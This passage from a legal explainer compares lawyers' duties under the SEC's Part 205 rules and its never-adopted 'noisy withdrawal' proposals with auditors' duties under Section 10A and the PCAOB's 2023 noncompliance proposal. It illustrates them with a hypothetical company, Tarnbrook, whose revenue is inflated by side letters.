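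An outside lawyer who met the conditions had to resign immediately from all the company's work, giving "professional considerations" as the reason. Within one business day, the lawyer had to notify the SEC in writing of the resignation and the stated reason. The lawyer also had to promptly disaffirm any statement in an SEC filing that he or she had helped prepare and now reasonably believed was or might be materially false or misleading. Disaffirming a statement means telling the SEC that one no longer stands behind it. The lawyer did not have to explain what was wrong.

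In-house lawyers did not have to resign, because the SEC thought that requirement would be unreasonably harsh. They had one business day to tell the SEC that they intended to disaffirm something in a suspect filing, and then had to disaffirm it promptly. An in-house lawyer who had not worked on any suspect filing did not have to tell the SEC anything. A company could therefore have limited its exposure by keeping its best-informed in-house lawyers away from its filings.

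The draft also required the general counsel to tell a resigning lawyer's replacement that the lawyer had left because of professional considerations. The SEC feared that otherwise a company could continue its fraud while its new lawyers slowly found the same evidence. If a company did not follow its compliance committee's instructions, the committee members, the general counsel and the chief executive were each responsible for notifying the SEC.

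Suppose these rules had applied to Tarnbrook. Investors can still rely on the quarterly report with its inflated $80 million, so the violation is continuing, and the annual report will soon repeat it. The partner believes the revenue is wrong and that investors will lose money when the truth comes out. If he resigns on Monday 23 February 2026, he must notify the SEC by the next day, six days before Tarnbrook plans to file. If he helped write the discussion of sales in the quarterly report, he must disaffirm it too. He would never mention the side letters, but the SEC would know that Tarnbrook's lawyer had resigned and no longer stood behind what the company said about its sales, so its staff would have a good idea of which documents to ask for.

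### Making the company disclose the withdrawal

More commenters opposed this proposal than supported it, and the vast majority asked the SEC to wait. When the SEC adopted the duty to report up in January 2003, it extended the comment period to 7 April and published an alternative under which the company would report the withdrawal.

The alternative applied in fewer cases and did not require lawyers to disaffirm anything. A lawyer had to reasonably conclude that there was "substantial evidence" of a violation that was under way or about to occur and likely to cause substantial injury. Past violations were not covered. An outside lawyer would resign and tell the company in writing that the reason was professional considerations. An in-house lawyer would stop work on the matter and tell the company in writing that its response was inadequate.

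The company would then have two business days to report the lawyer's notice, and the circumstances behind it, in a public filing. Lawyers who believed the company had dismissed them for reporting would also give notice, which would require the same filing, so a company could not escape disclosure by firing its lawyer first. If the company failed to file, the lawyer could tell the SEC but would not have to.

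The SEC hoped that this alternative would answer the complaint that it was turning lawyers against their clients, and would help foreign lawyers whose home countries forbade them to report. But it relied on a company to tell its shareholders that it had just ignored its lawyer. The SEC conceded that a company accused of wrongdoing may be less likely than its former lawyer to report the wrongdoing.

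At Tarnbrook, the partner gives notice on 23 February and the company has until 25 February to publish it. If it publishes, investors learn that its lawyer has resigned, and roughly why, before they see the annual report. If it doesn't, the partner decides whether to tell the SEC. The SEC also asked about an exception when a committee of independent directors, advised by an uninvolved lawyer, found that the departing lawyer had acted unreasonably or that the company had since responded properly. Tarnbrook's audit committee would apparently qualify as such a committee, even though the partner resigned because it refused to act.

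*File No. S7-45-02 "Noisy Withdrawal" Proposal* (Murdock, 2003) describes a milder alternative suggested by the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS), which insures law firms. The lawyer would notify the company that its response was inadequate, and the company would have to report that notice, but the lawyer would not have to resign. Charles Murdock, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, supported noisy withdrawal but found this alternative acceptable because it would trigger disclosure without requiring the lawyer to give up a client. For example, Tarnbrook's partner could keep advising the company on its leases while the company told the public that he considered its response inadequate.

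The SEC never adopted either of its versions, but it does not appear to have formally withdrawn them. It has not acted on them for more than twenty years. To revive one, the SEC would probably have to ask for new comments, since the arguments and estimates on file date from 2003.

### The argument for compulsion

The argument for noisy withdrawal begins with directors who hear of a violation and do nothing. Reporting up does not protect investors in that case, and Murdock credits the trade union federation AFL-CIO with raising the basic issue of how to protect them. How often directors behave like this matters, but the SEC did not know. It asked commenters how often companies ignored their lawyers' warnings and how often lawyers would have to withdraw.

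The SEC did have one recent example. A Florida lawyer believed that his employer, a large company, had inflated its profits by several million dollars by spreading over several years an expense it should have recognised immediately. He told its top executives, and the company fired him. In August 2002 the governors of the Florida Bar voted 22 to 15 that he could not tell the SEC. Florida required lawyers to disclose what was necessary to prevent a client's crime, but the bar's ethics staff treated the accounting as past misconduct even though it still had an effect. The case prompted the SEC to propose letting dismissed lawyers notify it. It is good evidence that state rules could silence a lawyer who had reported internally, but weaker evidence about boards, since he seems to have gone only to executives.

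The SEC thought that a lawyer's silent withdrawal would probably help a company carry out a continuing violation. The company gets new lawyers who don't know what the old ones knew, and investors see nothing unusual. This argument is persuasive when the departing lawyer's work is still in circulation, but less so when the lawyer had little to do with the misleading documents, because nobody was relying on that lawyer.

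Supporters also argued that the client has no good claim to secrecy. The client is the company, and some commenters told the SEC that neither an officer nor the board can validly order a lawyer, on the company's behalf, to stay silent about serious illegality. The law professor William Simon thought that considerably more demanding duties would be consistent with a company's real interest in confidentiality. This argument works well against directors who are protecting themselves, but less well against those who honestly think the lawyer is wrong, since directors normally decide what the company should do.

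The SEC expected directors to act once they knew that inaction would bring an investigation, so lawyers would rarely have to withdraw and alert the regulator. Murdock predicted that lawyers would never need to withdraw, because managers would settle most problems before the board heard of them and the board would settle the rest. An optional report would be a weaker threat, because directors could hope that the lawyer would rather keep the client.

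For a paperwork estimate, the SEC assumed that lawyers, executives and compliance committees would make about ten disclosures a year, or one for every 1,820 issuers. It put the resulting annual cost of outside lawyers at $15,000, but this covered only the time spent preparing notices. The estimate excluded the harm a company might suffer when its lawyer resigned and any harm from clients telling their lawyers less.

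### Candour and access to meetings

That harm was the opponents' main concern. The ABA warned that the proposal risked "driving a wedge into the attorney-client relationship". The Association of the Bar of the City of New York's *Comment to File No. S7-45-02* (2003) argues that if a lawyer's resignation can bring in the SEC, the client will see the lawyer as a possible adversary and disclose as little as possible. The lawyer will then give worse advice, it predicts, and the company will break the law more often. The association supported reporting up and wanted the SEC to see how well it worked before adding anything else.

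The SEC answered a similar complaint about letting lawyers disclose violations voluntarily by saying that most states already allowed such disclosures, some required them, and it had "seen no evidence" of damage to lawyers' relationships with clients. But experience with optional disclosure may not predict what happens under a duty, and clients may barely have noticed rules that states seldom enforced against securities lawyers. New Jersey, Wisconsin and Florida required some disclosures, so someone could have compared lawyers and clients there with those elsewhere, but neither the SEC nor the association cited such a comparison. The association relied on judges' statements that clients need confidentiality to speak freely. Those statements explain why the law protects confidentiality, but they do not measure how much clients would hold back.

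The association was particularly worried about internal investigations, arguing that employees would say less if the company's lawyers might become government informants. But lawyers already warn employees in these interviews that the company can choose to hand over what they say, and a noisy withdrawal would not have revealed their answers. An employee who understood the warning seems to have had little extra reason to hold back.

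ALAS and several others predicted more specifically that clients would exclude lawyers from meetings where the lawyers might learn of a violation. This is plausible, because executives can decide whom to invite. But the duty to report up already gives an executive who wants to hide a fraud from the board a reason to exclude the lawyer. Noisy withdrawal adds a reason mainly for executives whose board supports them. Companies also need securities lawyers for their filings, and a lawyer who cannot get answers may refuse to work on them. That limits how much executives can exclude lawyers, though they could still discuss sensitive matters without a lawyer present.

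### What the signal reveals

Another objection was that a noisy withdrawal indirectly reveals a client's secret. The SEC answered that the notice would not breach attorney-client privilege, since the words "professional considerations" reveal no communication between lawyer and client. That is probably right about privilege. But the duty of confidentiality is wider, and the SEC's position is awkward there because it also said that noisy withdrawal would mean "virtually ensuring an immediate inquiry" if the directors did not act. A notice that reliably starts an investigation gives investigators some information, and they can use a disaffirmed passage to work out where to look.

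The SEC's better reply was that confidentiality has exceptions. By its count, nearly forty states let lawyers disclose confidential information to prevent a client's crime or fraud, or to repair the damage if the client had used the lawyer's services. If lawyers may reveal the facts, it is hard to object to a signal that reveals less. This argument applies only in those states and only to conduct that meets their rules, and it treats the signal as a disclosure that needs justifying.

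Morgan objected that the signal conveys too little. He compared noisy withdrawal to charades and gave the example of a tax lawyer who hears from a friend inside the company that its new patent may be invalid. If she reports this, gets no adequate answer and has to resign, the SEC and investors will suspect a tax problem. Markets may work worse with a misleading clue than with none. Morgan wanted reporting out to be optional, and he wanted lawyers who did it to give actual facts. He was willing to require withdrawal under a standard like the SEC's, but only from work connected with the violation.

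His example is strongest as an objection to the bare notice of resignation. Disaffirming a filing would leave less to guess, although the tax lawyer might have no suspect statement of her own to disaffirm. The alternative would have solved the problem by requiring the company to describe the circumstances, but the Association of the Bar of the City of New York thought that this endangered privilege even more. American courts apply different tests for a company's privilege, and companies could not be sure which disclosures would forfeit it, an objection that becomes stronger as the report becomes clearer.

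### Defensive reporting

Opponents also expected lawyers to report too much. A lawyer who stays silent risks punishment by the SEC, while a needless report mostly hurts the client. Morgan pointed out that even an internal report can be costly, because it can lead to an outside investigation in which lawyers search company records and employees hire lawyers of their own. He thought the aim should be the best amount of reporting, not the most. The New York association feared that nervous lawyers would resign publicly over minor disagreements, and that investors would eventually ignore such resignations.

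The main reply is that withdrawal also harms the lawyer, since a partner who resigns from all of a company's work loses the fees and perhaps other clients who hear about it. The threshold also requires an actual belief that there is a violation, a likelihood of substantial injury and a refusal by the directors. Murdock thought this standard dealt with the difficult cases, and he agreed with ALAS that "likely" should mean more probable than not. The objection is stronger against the duty to report up, because a lawyer loses much less by reporting. Morgan's example of a tax lawyer illustrates how over-reporting could happen, though Morgan acknowledged that one hypothetical proves little. Nobody had data, because no such duty existed nationwide for securities lawyers.

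Too much reporting would do more damage under the January 2003 alternative, because the public would see every withdrawal. The New York association predicted that investors would sell immediately, before finding out why the lawyer had withdrawn, even if the lawyer and the company merely disagreed on a close question. Under the original proposal, the company could have made its case to the SEC first. The association gave no figures for how share prices had reacted to lawyers' resignations, and companies had rarely had to announce them. The SEC acknowledged that investors might treat a resignation as proof of wrongdoing and that the company's cost of capital might rise.

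The association did support one objection with facts. It argued that two business days was too short for independent directors to have a new lawyer investigate and decide whether the company could avoid disclosure. The SEC began looking into Tyco in July 2000 but did not name its executives in a civil fraud complaint until September 2002. It took about a year to bring a case against Qwest executives. Those were full investigations of large frauds, whereas the directors would have had to answer a narrower question. Tarnbrook's audit committee would also have known about the side letters for two weeks by the time the partner resigned. Even so, a lawyer hired on 23 February could hardly review the evidence and give a responsible opinion by 25 February.

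### The SEC's authority

The SEC admitted that its proposal went beyond what section 307 expressly required. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York concluded that the agency had no power to adopt it. States have traditionally regulated lawyers, and the Supreme Court held in 1986 that a federal agency can override state law only when it acts within authority that Congress has given it. The association reasoned that Congress, by staying silent, had not given the SEC that authority.

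Susan Koniak and other academics had argued the opposite. While Congress was settling the final text, the ABA asked it to declare that the SEC's rules would yield to state ethics codes. Congress did not, and the academics inferred that it meant federal rules to prevail. The ABA is right that this is thin evidence, since legislators can ignore a request for many reasons. The wording of section 307 helps the SEC more, because it calls for "minimum standards of professional conduct", "including" a rule on reporting up, which suggests that Congress expected other standards as well. Murdock also pointed out that Congress can authorise a rule without requiring it. The SEC had a respectable case, but a court might still have hesitated to read such general words as authorising so large a change to lawyers' duties.

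The association also objected that the SEC, as a prosecutor, would be regulating the lawyers who defend companies against it. The concern had some basis, because the SEC had said that even a lawyer defending a company in an SEC investigation might have to resign and notify the agency. The final Part 205 largely resolved it by letting a colourable defence count as an appropriate response, so neither version of the proposal would have applied to a lawyer with such a defence to present. The same provision would have weakened both versions in ordinary cases like Tarnbrook's.

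### Permission to tell the SEC

What the SEC did adopt, in January 2003, was a permission. Under Part 205, as the SEC explains, a lawyer may reveal confidential information to the agency without the company's consent, to the extent that the lawyer reasonably believes necessary, for any of three purposes:

- To prevent a material violation that is likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
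- To prevent the company from committing perjury, inducing others to commit it, or making false statements likely to defraud the SEC, in an SEC investigation or administrative proceeding.
- To rectify the consequences of a material violation that has caused or may cause substantial financial injury, if the company used the lawyer's services to commit it.

On 23 February, Tarnbrook's partner may tell the SEC about the side letters to stop the company from repeating the inflated revenue in its annual report. If Tarnbrook used his services to prepare the false quarterly report, he may also tell the SEC to help put that right. He can explain exactly what is wrong, which a noisy withdrawal would not have let him do. The text does not expressly require him to report up first, but he might find it hard to show that going to the SEC was necessary if he had never gone to the directors. He would also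 comply fully with Part 205 if he said nothing and kept whatever work Tarnbrook still gives him, provided that he did not help with the false filing.

The SEC's original draft also included the permission to disclose. The agency reasoned then that this permission would probably be sufficient to protect investors because noisy withdrawal would be compulsory. It later adopted the permission without the noisy withdrawal requirement. Morgan thought permission was enough, citing the American Law Institute, which had examined both approaches in its work on the law governing lawyers and found permissive disclosure to be the prevailing rule and the right one. That is a considered professional judgement, but it does not establish how many lawyers would use the permission against a paying client.

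### Model Rules 1.6 and 1.13(c)

When Morgan wrote to the SEC in April 2003, the ABA's Model Rule 1.6 still prevented a lawyer from revealing a client's financial fraud. In 2002 the ABA's task force on corporate responsibility had recommended making some such disclosures mandatory. In August 2003 the ABA's governing body chose to permit them instead. That decision probably made it easier for the SEC to leave its proposals unadopted.

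Under the amended Rule 1.6, a lawyer may disclose what is reasonably necessary to prevent a client's crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause substantial financial injury to someone else. After the crime or fraud has been committed, the lawyer may also disclose to prevent, reduce or repair such injury. In both cases the client must have used the lawyer's services to further the crime or fraud. Part 205 is broader because it also covers material violations that are neither crimes nor frauds. If Tarnbrook's finance staff counted the $10 million by honest mistake and the directors simply failed to deal with it, Part 205 might permit a disclosure that Rule 1.6 did not.

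Model Rule 1.13(c) permits a lawyer to disclose a client organisation's confidential information if the lawyer has reported a clear violation of law up to its highest authority, and that authority insists on the violation or fails to deal with it in time. The lawyer must reasonably believe that the violation is reasonably certain to cause the organisation substantial injury, and may disclose only what is necessary to prevent that injury. The permission applies even if Rule 1.6 would forbid the disclosure, and even if the organisation did not use the lawyer's services in the violation. It does not apply to lawyers whom the organisation has hired to investigate an alleged violation or to defend it against one.

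Rule 1.13(c) protects the organisation, not its investors, so Tarnbrook's partner would have to believe that continued concealment would hurt Tarnbrook, perhaps because later penalties and lawsuits would cost it more than a correction now. That is often true of accounting fraud. The directors might reply that the distributors will probably keep the equipment and nobody will ever ask, in which case the partner's disclosure would cause the harm. The partner would also need to have taken the matter to the highest authority that could act for Tarnbrook, normally the full board, whereas Part 205 let him stop at the audit committee.

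### States that forbid disclosure

States decide whether to adopt the ABA's rules, and not all of them have allowed lawyers to disclose financial wrongdoing. The SEC maintains that a state may not forbid what Part 205 permits. A New Jersey lawyer must still disclose a planned fraud when state rules require it, because the SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003) lets states impose additional obligations that are "not inconsistent with the application of this part".

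Washington's bar association disagreed, and in July 2003 it advised lawyers not to reveal confidences to the SEC unless the state's own rules allowed it. Because Part 205 permits disclosure but does not require it, a lawyer can obey both sets of rules by staying silent, so on this view there is no conflict for federal law to resolve. The SEC's general counsel had seen this argument in the bar's draft and rejected it, writing to the bar that the federal rule prevailed. Part 205 also provides that lawyers who comply with it in good faith are not subject to discipline under inconsistent state standards. The bar answered that a lawyer who ignored its advice could not generally claim to have acted in good faith.

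The Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* helps the SEC. The Court held that a federal regulation allowing savings institutions to enforce a certain mortgage clause overrode California's limits on the clause. Lenders could have obeyed both by not enforcing it, but California had taken away a choice that the federal regulator meant them to have. The same argument applies to lawyers if Congress gave the SEC enough authority to create the choice, which is the question in dispute over section 307. Washington State later changed its rules to permit disclosure of many financial crimes and frauds, which removed much of the practical conflict there.

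California remains stricter. Its statute requires a lawyer to preserve a client's secrets "at every peril to himself or herself", and the exception for preventing crimes covers only those likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm. California's version of Rule 1.13, in force since 2018, requires lawyers to report up within the organisation but does not let them reveal confidences outside it. A committee of the state bar's business law section challenged the SEC's view in 2003 and warned that California lawyers could not safely rely on it.

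If Tarnbrook's partner practises in San Francisco, he therefore takes a risk by telling the SEC about the side letters. If the SEC is wrong about its authority, the state could discipline him for a disclosure that no rule required. He takes no such risk by staying silent. If noisy withdrawal had been compulsory, he could not have obeyed both the SEC and California, but he could have argued that federal law left him no choice.

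## What an auditor must do on finding an illegal act

Tarnbrook's outside lawyer can choose whether to tell the SEC about the side letters, but its auditors would have to if the company refused to act. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act (*§ 78j–1* of the U.S. Code) sets out what auditors must do about a client's illegal acts. In March 1997, the SEC published rules implementing the section's reporting requirements, and they took effect that April (SEC, 1997).

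Section 10A put these duties on the "independent public accountant" until 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed the term to "registered public accounting firm". FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms Has Important Consequences* interprets this change as making the whole firm liable rather than the individual accountant. Part 205, by contrast, binds individual lawyers. If one of Tarnbrook's auditors saw the side letters and another saw only the revenue figures, their firm would find it harder than a law firm to argue that nobody had enough evidence to act.

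Audit firms register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under the SEC's supervision, it inspects the firms that audit issuers, writes auditing standards and disciplines auditors.

### Looking for illegal acts

Every audit must include procedures that give the auditors reasonable assurance, meaning a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, of finding any illegal act with a direct and material effect on the accounts. An act has a direct effect if it makes a figure in the accounts wrong, as when a company illegally underpays its taxes and owes more than its accounts show. Pollution has an indirect effect because it changes the accounts only if it leads to a consequence such as a fine or a lawsuit. The PCAOB staff guide *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts*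 (2024) explains that auditors must be aware that violations with indirect effects may have occurred, but have to investigate only when specific information comes to their attention. The side letters have a direct effect because they determine how much revenue Tarnbrook may count.

An audit firm must act on much weaker evidence than a lawyer. It must investigate any information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred", even if the act seems too small to affect the accounts. An illegal act is a violation of any law, or of any regulation with the force of law, so the duty extends well beyond securities fraud. In a 2002 case involving the company Solucorp, a federal court held that the SEC need not show that an accountant acted fraudulently or even recklessly to prove a violation. According to FindLaw, the court reasoned that Congress would not have told auditors to determine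 whether an illegal act was likely if their duty began only once they knew of one.

The firm must then decide whether an illegal act is likely and, if so, work out its possible effect on the accounts, including fines, penalties and damages. PCAOB standards require auditors to question managers senior to the people involved, if possible. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the auditors consult the company's lawyers or other specialists and do more checks if necessary. Tarnbrook's general counsel questioned only the head of sales, who had signed the letters. An auditor who did the same would probably breach these standards.

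### Telling management and the audit committee

The firm must inform the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee, or the board if there is no such committee, is adequately informed. Before the firm issues its audit report, the committee or board must learn what happened, the circumstances, and the effect on the accounts.

The only exception is for an illegal act that is "clearly inconsequential". PCAOB staff give the example of an act far below materiality. A delivery driver's parking fine would qualify, but a small bribe might not, because an illegal payment can be material if it could reasonably lead to a large liability or loss of revenue. If Tarnbrook paid an official $20,000 to win a $15 million contract, its auditors would have to consider how losing the contract would affect its accounts.

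### When the SEC must be told

The firm must report to the full board if the audit committee already knows about the illegal act and the firm concludes that all of these conditions hold:

- The illegal act materially affects the accounts.
- Senior managers have not dealt with it promptly and properly, and the board has not made them do so.
- The failure to act is reasonably expected to justify the firm's resignation or a departure from its standard audit report.

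In a standard report, the auditor states without reservation that the accounts are fair. If a company has not properly accounted for or disclosed a material illegal act, PCAOB standards require a qualified opinion, which objects to part of the accounts, or an adverse opinion, which rejects them as a whole. An uncorrected material misstatement should therefore nearly always satisfy the last condition. That condition matters more when a company honestly discloses a violation in its accounts but continues it. A standard report may then be appropriate, so the audit firm has to decide whether the violation justifies resigning.

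The firm must deliver its conclusions, known as a Section 10A report, directly to the board as soon as practicable. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and must give the firm a copy of the notice. If the firm has not received a copy by the end of that day, it must either resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day.

An auditor cannot avoid reporting by resigning, although this wording suggests that it could, and the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission "Rule 10A-1"* (2025) summarises the options in the same way. Under the statute's next paragraph, a firm that resigns must still send the SEC its report within one business day of the company's failure to notify the agency, so resigning gives it no extra time. The one apparent exception is when the company notifies the SEC on time but does not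 send the firm a copy, and in that case the SEC already knows.

However, a firm could avoid this duty by resigning while it is still investigating, because Section 10A requires a report after resignation only if the firm has already reported to the board. The company would have to announce the change of auditor in a public filing, but that could reveal much less than a Section 10A report.

### The side letters on a timeline

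Suppose Tarnbrook's auditors find the side letters while checking the draft accounts for 2025, which show revenue of $300 million and a pre-tax profit of $20 million. The distributors can still return the equipment until late March 2026, so assume that none of the $10 million counts as 2025 revenue. The equipment cost Tarnbrook $6 million to make, so removing the sales lowers profit by $4 million, to $16 million. The draft therefore overstates profit by 25 per cent, which is very likely material.

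The early steps are the same whatever the board later does:

- **Monday 12 January 2026:** The auditors find the letters and must look into them.
- **Wednesday 14 January:** They question the chief financial officer, who is senior to the head of sales and says he has never seen the letters.
- **Wednesday 21 January:** Both distributors confirm that they can return the equipment. The firm concludes that Tarnbrook probably broke the law by filing a quarterly report with false revenue.
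- **Thursday 22 January:** The firm informs the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the audit committee.

If the board corrects the accounts, the auditors never send a Section 10A report. On 6 February the directors order management to remove the $10 million, correct the published figures for the September quarter and suspend the head of sales. The auditors check the new figures and give a standard report, and Tarnbrook files on 2 March as planned. The SEC and investors learn about the false revenue from Tarnbrook's public correction.

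A board that refuses faces a much faster sequence:

- **Friday 6 February:** The directors reply that they will change nothing.
- **Wednesday 18 February:** After trying again to persuade them, the firm concludes that all three conditions hold.
- **Thursday 19 February:** It delivers a Section 10A report to the full board.
- **Friday 20 February:** Tarnbrook must notify the SEC and give the firm a copy of the notice by the end of the day. No copy arrives.
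- **Monday 23 February:** The firm must send its report to the SEC, whether or not it resigns.

The SEC therefore has the auditors' conclusions a week before Tarnbrook plans to file. In the earlier example, Tarnbrook's lawyer also finished objecting on 23 February and had no further duty.

But the firm took more than five weeks after the letters to make a Section 10A report. The one-day deadlines are strict, but they start only when the board receives the report. Until then, the firm has to meet only looser standards such as "as soon as practicable". A firm that did not want to confront its client could keep asking for more information, and the SEC would have to show that the delay was unreasonable.

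### How many cases drop out

Most illegal acts that auditors notice should never lead to a Section 10A report. The table below starts with 1,000 signs of possible illegality and applies each condition in turn. The proportions are invented to show how the conditions combine.

| Condition | Cases that drop out | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| There is information that an illegal act may have occurred | – | 1,000 |
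| An illegal act is likely | 500 | 500 |
| It is not clearly inconsequential, so the audit committee must know | 300 | 200 |
| Its effect on the accounts is material | 160 | 40 |
| Management and the board do not remedy it in time | 36 | 4 |
| The failure justifies resigning or a non-standard report | 1 | 3 |

In this example, the audit committee hears about 200 illegal acts, but only three lead to a Section 10A report. That number depends heavily on how often boards remedy the material cases, which is 90 per cent of the time here. If they remedied only 70 per cent, 12 cases would reach the last condition and about nine would lead to reports. A low number of reports could therefore mean that boards usually remedy the problem, or that auditors rarely get as far as concluding that a board has failed to act. The SEC, which receives about five reports a year, attributes the small number to the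 high threshold.

### Protection, penalties and confidentiality

Nobody can win a private lawsuit against an audit firm over a finding, conclusion or statement in a report the firm sends to the SEC under section 10A. Without this protection, Tarnbrook might sue its auditors for saying it had broken the law, or shareholders might sue them when the share price fell. The protection does not cover a careless audit or a failure to report.

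Section 10A's protection also has a possible gap, because it covers reports to the SEC but not the earlier report to the board. The SEC partly filled this gap with Rule 10A-1, which extends the protection to a copy of the auditor's report that the company sends to the agency. But according to the text on FindLaw, the rule lets the company send a summary instead and does not expressly extend the protection in that case.

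The SEC can fine an audit firm that wilfully fails to resign or report when the company has not given it a copy of the notice. It can also fine a firm that resigns without reporting, and anyone else who caused the violation, such as the partner in charge of the audit. This penalty does not apply to failures at earlier steps, such as investigating or telling the audit committee. But Section 10A leaves the SEC's other powers intact, so the agency can still bring a case against an auditor who ignored the side letters.

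Rule 10A-1 also determines what the SEC receives and who else can see it. The company sends its notice to the agency's Office of the Chief Accountant. The notice must identify the company and the auditor, give the date of the auditor's report, and either summarise the report or include a copy. A summary must describe the likely illegal act and its possible effect on the accounts. The company may add its own views. The notice gives the SEC far more information than a lawyer's noisy withdrawal would have.

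The SEC treats these notices and reports as investigative records, so the public generally cannot get them through a freedom-of-information request, but the agency can share them with other law enforcement bodies. One objection to the SEC's January 2003 alternative for lawyers was that investors would sell before they knew whether the accusation was true, and confidentiality avoids this problem. The company and its auditor must still make any public disclosure that other rules require. The SEC thinks neither is likely to contradict its confidential report in a public filing.

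The SEC says the reports give it an early warning and the requirement gives auditors more leverage over management. This leverage is plausible because a manager who knows that the SEC will soon hear about a violation has a strong reason to correct it. But its effect is hard to measure, since no Section 10A report is made when the pressure works.

### The auditor's duty and the lawyer's

| | Lawyer under Part 205 | Auditor under section 10A |
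|---|---|---|
| Duty to look | None | Must use procedures designed to detect illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the accounts |
| Trigger | Credible evidence that a material violation is reasonably likely | Information that an illegal act may have occurred starts an inquiry, and the audit committee must know of any illegal act that is not clearly inconsequential |
| Recipient | General counsel, then the audit committee or other directors | Management and the audit committee, then the full board |
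| Deadline | "Forthwith" to the general counsel, with no fixed number of days | As soon as practicable within the company, then one business day for the company to notify the SEC and one more for the auditor |
| Outside notice | Optional | Compulsory if the company does not notify the SEC after a Section 10A report |

A colourable defence can end a lawyer's duty, but section 10A makes no such exception for auditors. Even if a second law firm found a colourable defence for Tarnbrook's revenue figure, the auditors would still have to decide whether the figure was wrong. A weak legal argument would be little help to a company that needed them to approve the figure.

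The auditor's duty to alert the SEC is also limited to illegal acts that have a material effect on the accounts. Suppose Tarnbrook's directors ignore a safety violation that endangers factory workers but would cost the company very little. The auditors must tell the audit committee once they know about it. PCAOB standards let them resign if nothing changes, but section 10A doesn't require them to tell the SEC or the safety regulator. Congress designed the duty to protect investors, and it protects other people only when harming them would cost the company enough to materially affect the accounts.

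### The PCAOB's 2023 proposal

On 6 June 2023 the PCAOB (2023) proposed to replace its 1988 standard on illegal acts. Under that standard, an audit does not normally include procedures designed to detect violations that indirectly affect the accounts. The proposal would have dropped the distinction between direct and indirect effects and required auditors to identify every law whose violation could reasonably have a material effect on the accounts, assess the risk that the company was breaking it, and look for signs of a violation.

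Auditors would also have had to study how the company manages its compliance, and to ask management, the audit committee and the internal auditors about it. They would have drawn on more outside information, such as press coverage and analysts' reports. If they found a potential violation, they would have told management and the audit committee, and later reported the results of their evaluation.

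Suppose Tarnbrook's factory uses toxic solvents and an illegal discharge could cost the company $5 million. Under the current standard, its auditors must perform special procedures to check whether the factory obeys pollution law only if they receive specific information about a violation. Under the proposal, they would have had to check even without such information, because $5 million is nearly a third of Tarnbrook's corrected profit. The three conditions for a Section 10A report would have stayed the same, since the PCAOB cannot change a statute. But auditors who looked for more violations would probably have found more, and some of those cases might have reached the SEC.

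The PCAOB argued that breaches of environmental and money-laundering rules can lead to large fines, that investors lose more the longer violations go undetected, and that the distinction between direct and indirect effects confused investors. Its chair, Erica Williams, said in a news release quoted by the Journal of Accountancy that auditors who caught problems sooner could help companies "course-correct".

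### Objections on cost and competence

This project was one of 14 on the PCAOB's agenda. Duane DesParte, a PCAOB board member, feared that together they were making audits broader and more expensive, and changing the auditor's role, without a full account of the costs and benefits. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the audit profession, quoted him in its comment letter and agreed, although it supported enhancing auditors' responsibilities in this area. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also criticized the PCAOB's cost-benefit case.

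Other critics doubted that auditors and audit committees were competent to do the work. *PCAOB's "NOCLAR" Proposal* (2024), a round-up of comments, lists the complaint that auditors would take on tasks belonging to management and its lawyers. (NOCLAR stands for noncompliance with laws and regulations.) This might also weaken auditors' independence, since they could end up checking work they had helped to do. *PCAOB Closes Comment Period on Proposal to Expand Auditor Responsibility* (2023), from the law firm Sidley, says audit committees would hear about matters immaterial to the accounts, which many committees lacked the expertise to judge.

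Sidley's complaint is partly about existing law, since Section 10A already requires auditors to tell the audit committee about immaterial illegal acts unless they are clearly inconsequential. PCAOB staff also point out that auditors must already evaluate any possible violation that comes to their attention, under any law, and can call on specialists. This only partly answers the concern about competence. An auditor who receives a letter from an environmental regulator knows which specialist to hire, but one who has to search for violations must first know enough about pollution law to recognise the signs. The proposal covers only laws that could materially affect the accounts, but auditors would still have to survey a company's legal obligations to identify those laws.

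Investors' representatives replied that the work was not really new. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, argued that auditors were already responsible for considering violations of law. In its 2018 survey, members ranked the subject third among their priorities for audit regulators. The survey is good evidence that these investors wanted more from auditors, but it came five years before the proposal and does not show whether the proposal's benefits would justify its cost.

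The number of comment letters on the PCAOB's proposal to revise audit requirements for non-compliance with laws is a poor guide to who was right. *PCAOB Faces Competing Requests in Revising Audit Requirements for Non-Compliance with Laws* (Ho, 2023) reported that the PCAOB had received 121 letters by 10 August 2023, an unusually high number. The Center for Audit Quality's *Noncompliance with Laws and Regulations (NOCLAR) Comment Letter Analysis* later counted 139 and found consistent views in a large majority of them. But Accounting Today's *PCAOB calls off NOCLAR for this year* reported that the Center and the Chamber of Commerce had organised a letter-writing campaign, so many of the letters may not reflect independent opinions.

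### Where the proposal stands

The PCAOB held a public roundtable on 6 March 2024 and reopened the comment period until 18 March, according to its *Docket 051*. In November it issued the staff guide to auditors' existing duties instead of a new standard. Ho's *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (2024) reported that a spokesperson then said the board would take no further action on the proposal that year. The PCAOB's new leaders dropped nearly all of its pending projects in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026).

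On 23 June 2026 the PCAOB returned to the subject, asking for comments on its priorities and saying it would reconsider the feedback on the 2023 proposal (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). The audit profession now wanted the PCAOB to take up the issue. In August the Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) recommended giving priority to projects on fraud and noncompliance, though that is not an endorsement of the 2023 text. The PCAOB updated its agenda around the start of October (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

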